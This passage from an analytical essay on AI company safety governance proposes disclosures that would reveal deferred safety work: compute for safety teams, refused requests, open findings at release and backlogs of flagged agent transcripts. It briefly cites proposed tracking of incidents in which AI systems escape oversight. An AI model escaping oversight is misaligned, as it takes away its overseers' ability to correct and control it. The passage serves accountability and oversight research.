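Cash also can't immediately buy scarce resources such as chips or experienced security engineers. Managers still decide which teams get the ones the company already has, and Anthropic's transfer of 150 people is an example of how fast they can change those assignments.

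The delays are better evidence, though most of them followed an incident. PG&E also stopped its dividend after the fires, which doesn't show that it had been careful before them. Anthropic's delayed training run is stronger evidence because the company presents it as separate from the break-ins. An outsider who wanted evidence of a company's priorities before an accident would look for more decisions like that one.

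### Disclosures that would make deferral visible

Outside assessors can already see more than the public. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

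Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable objection to publishing details that speed up research, but it applies much less to how many chips a safety team requested and received. Attackers could exploit unfixed weaknesses, so a company might show those to assessors first and publish them after fixing them.

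Researchers have proposed some of the necessary measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, incidents in which AI systems escape oversight, and whether capabilities are advancing faster than safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its compute by type of work and publish the split. They want to verify a slowdown in which capability research might fall from 66% of compute to 20%. They think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, which is accurate enough to verify that slowdown but probably too coarse to check a safety share of about 6%.

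The disclosures most useful to an outsider looking for deferred work would be:

- Promised and delivered compute for safety work, with the total and the period fixed in advance. OpenAI's 2023 promise left both open to interpretation.
- Requests from safety teams for chips, staff or more time, and how many of them managers refused or postponed.
- Open findings at release, meaning every safety problem that testers had reported and the company had not fixed when customers got the model. This would be the nearest equivalent to PG&E's list of marked trees.
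- The testing time planned for each model and the time testers actually had, including those from outside.
- The number of flagged agent transcripts still awaiting review, and the number of days between each incident and its discovery.
- For every change to a safety policy, what the previous version would have required of the company at that moment.
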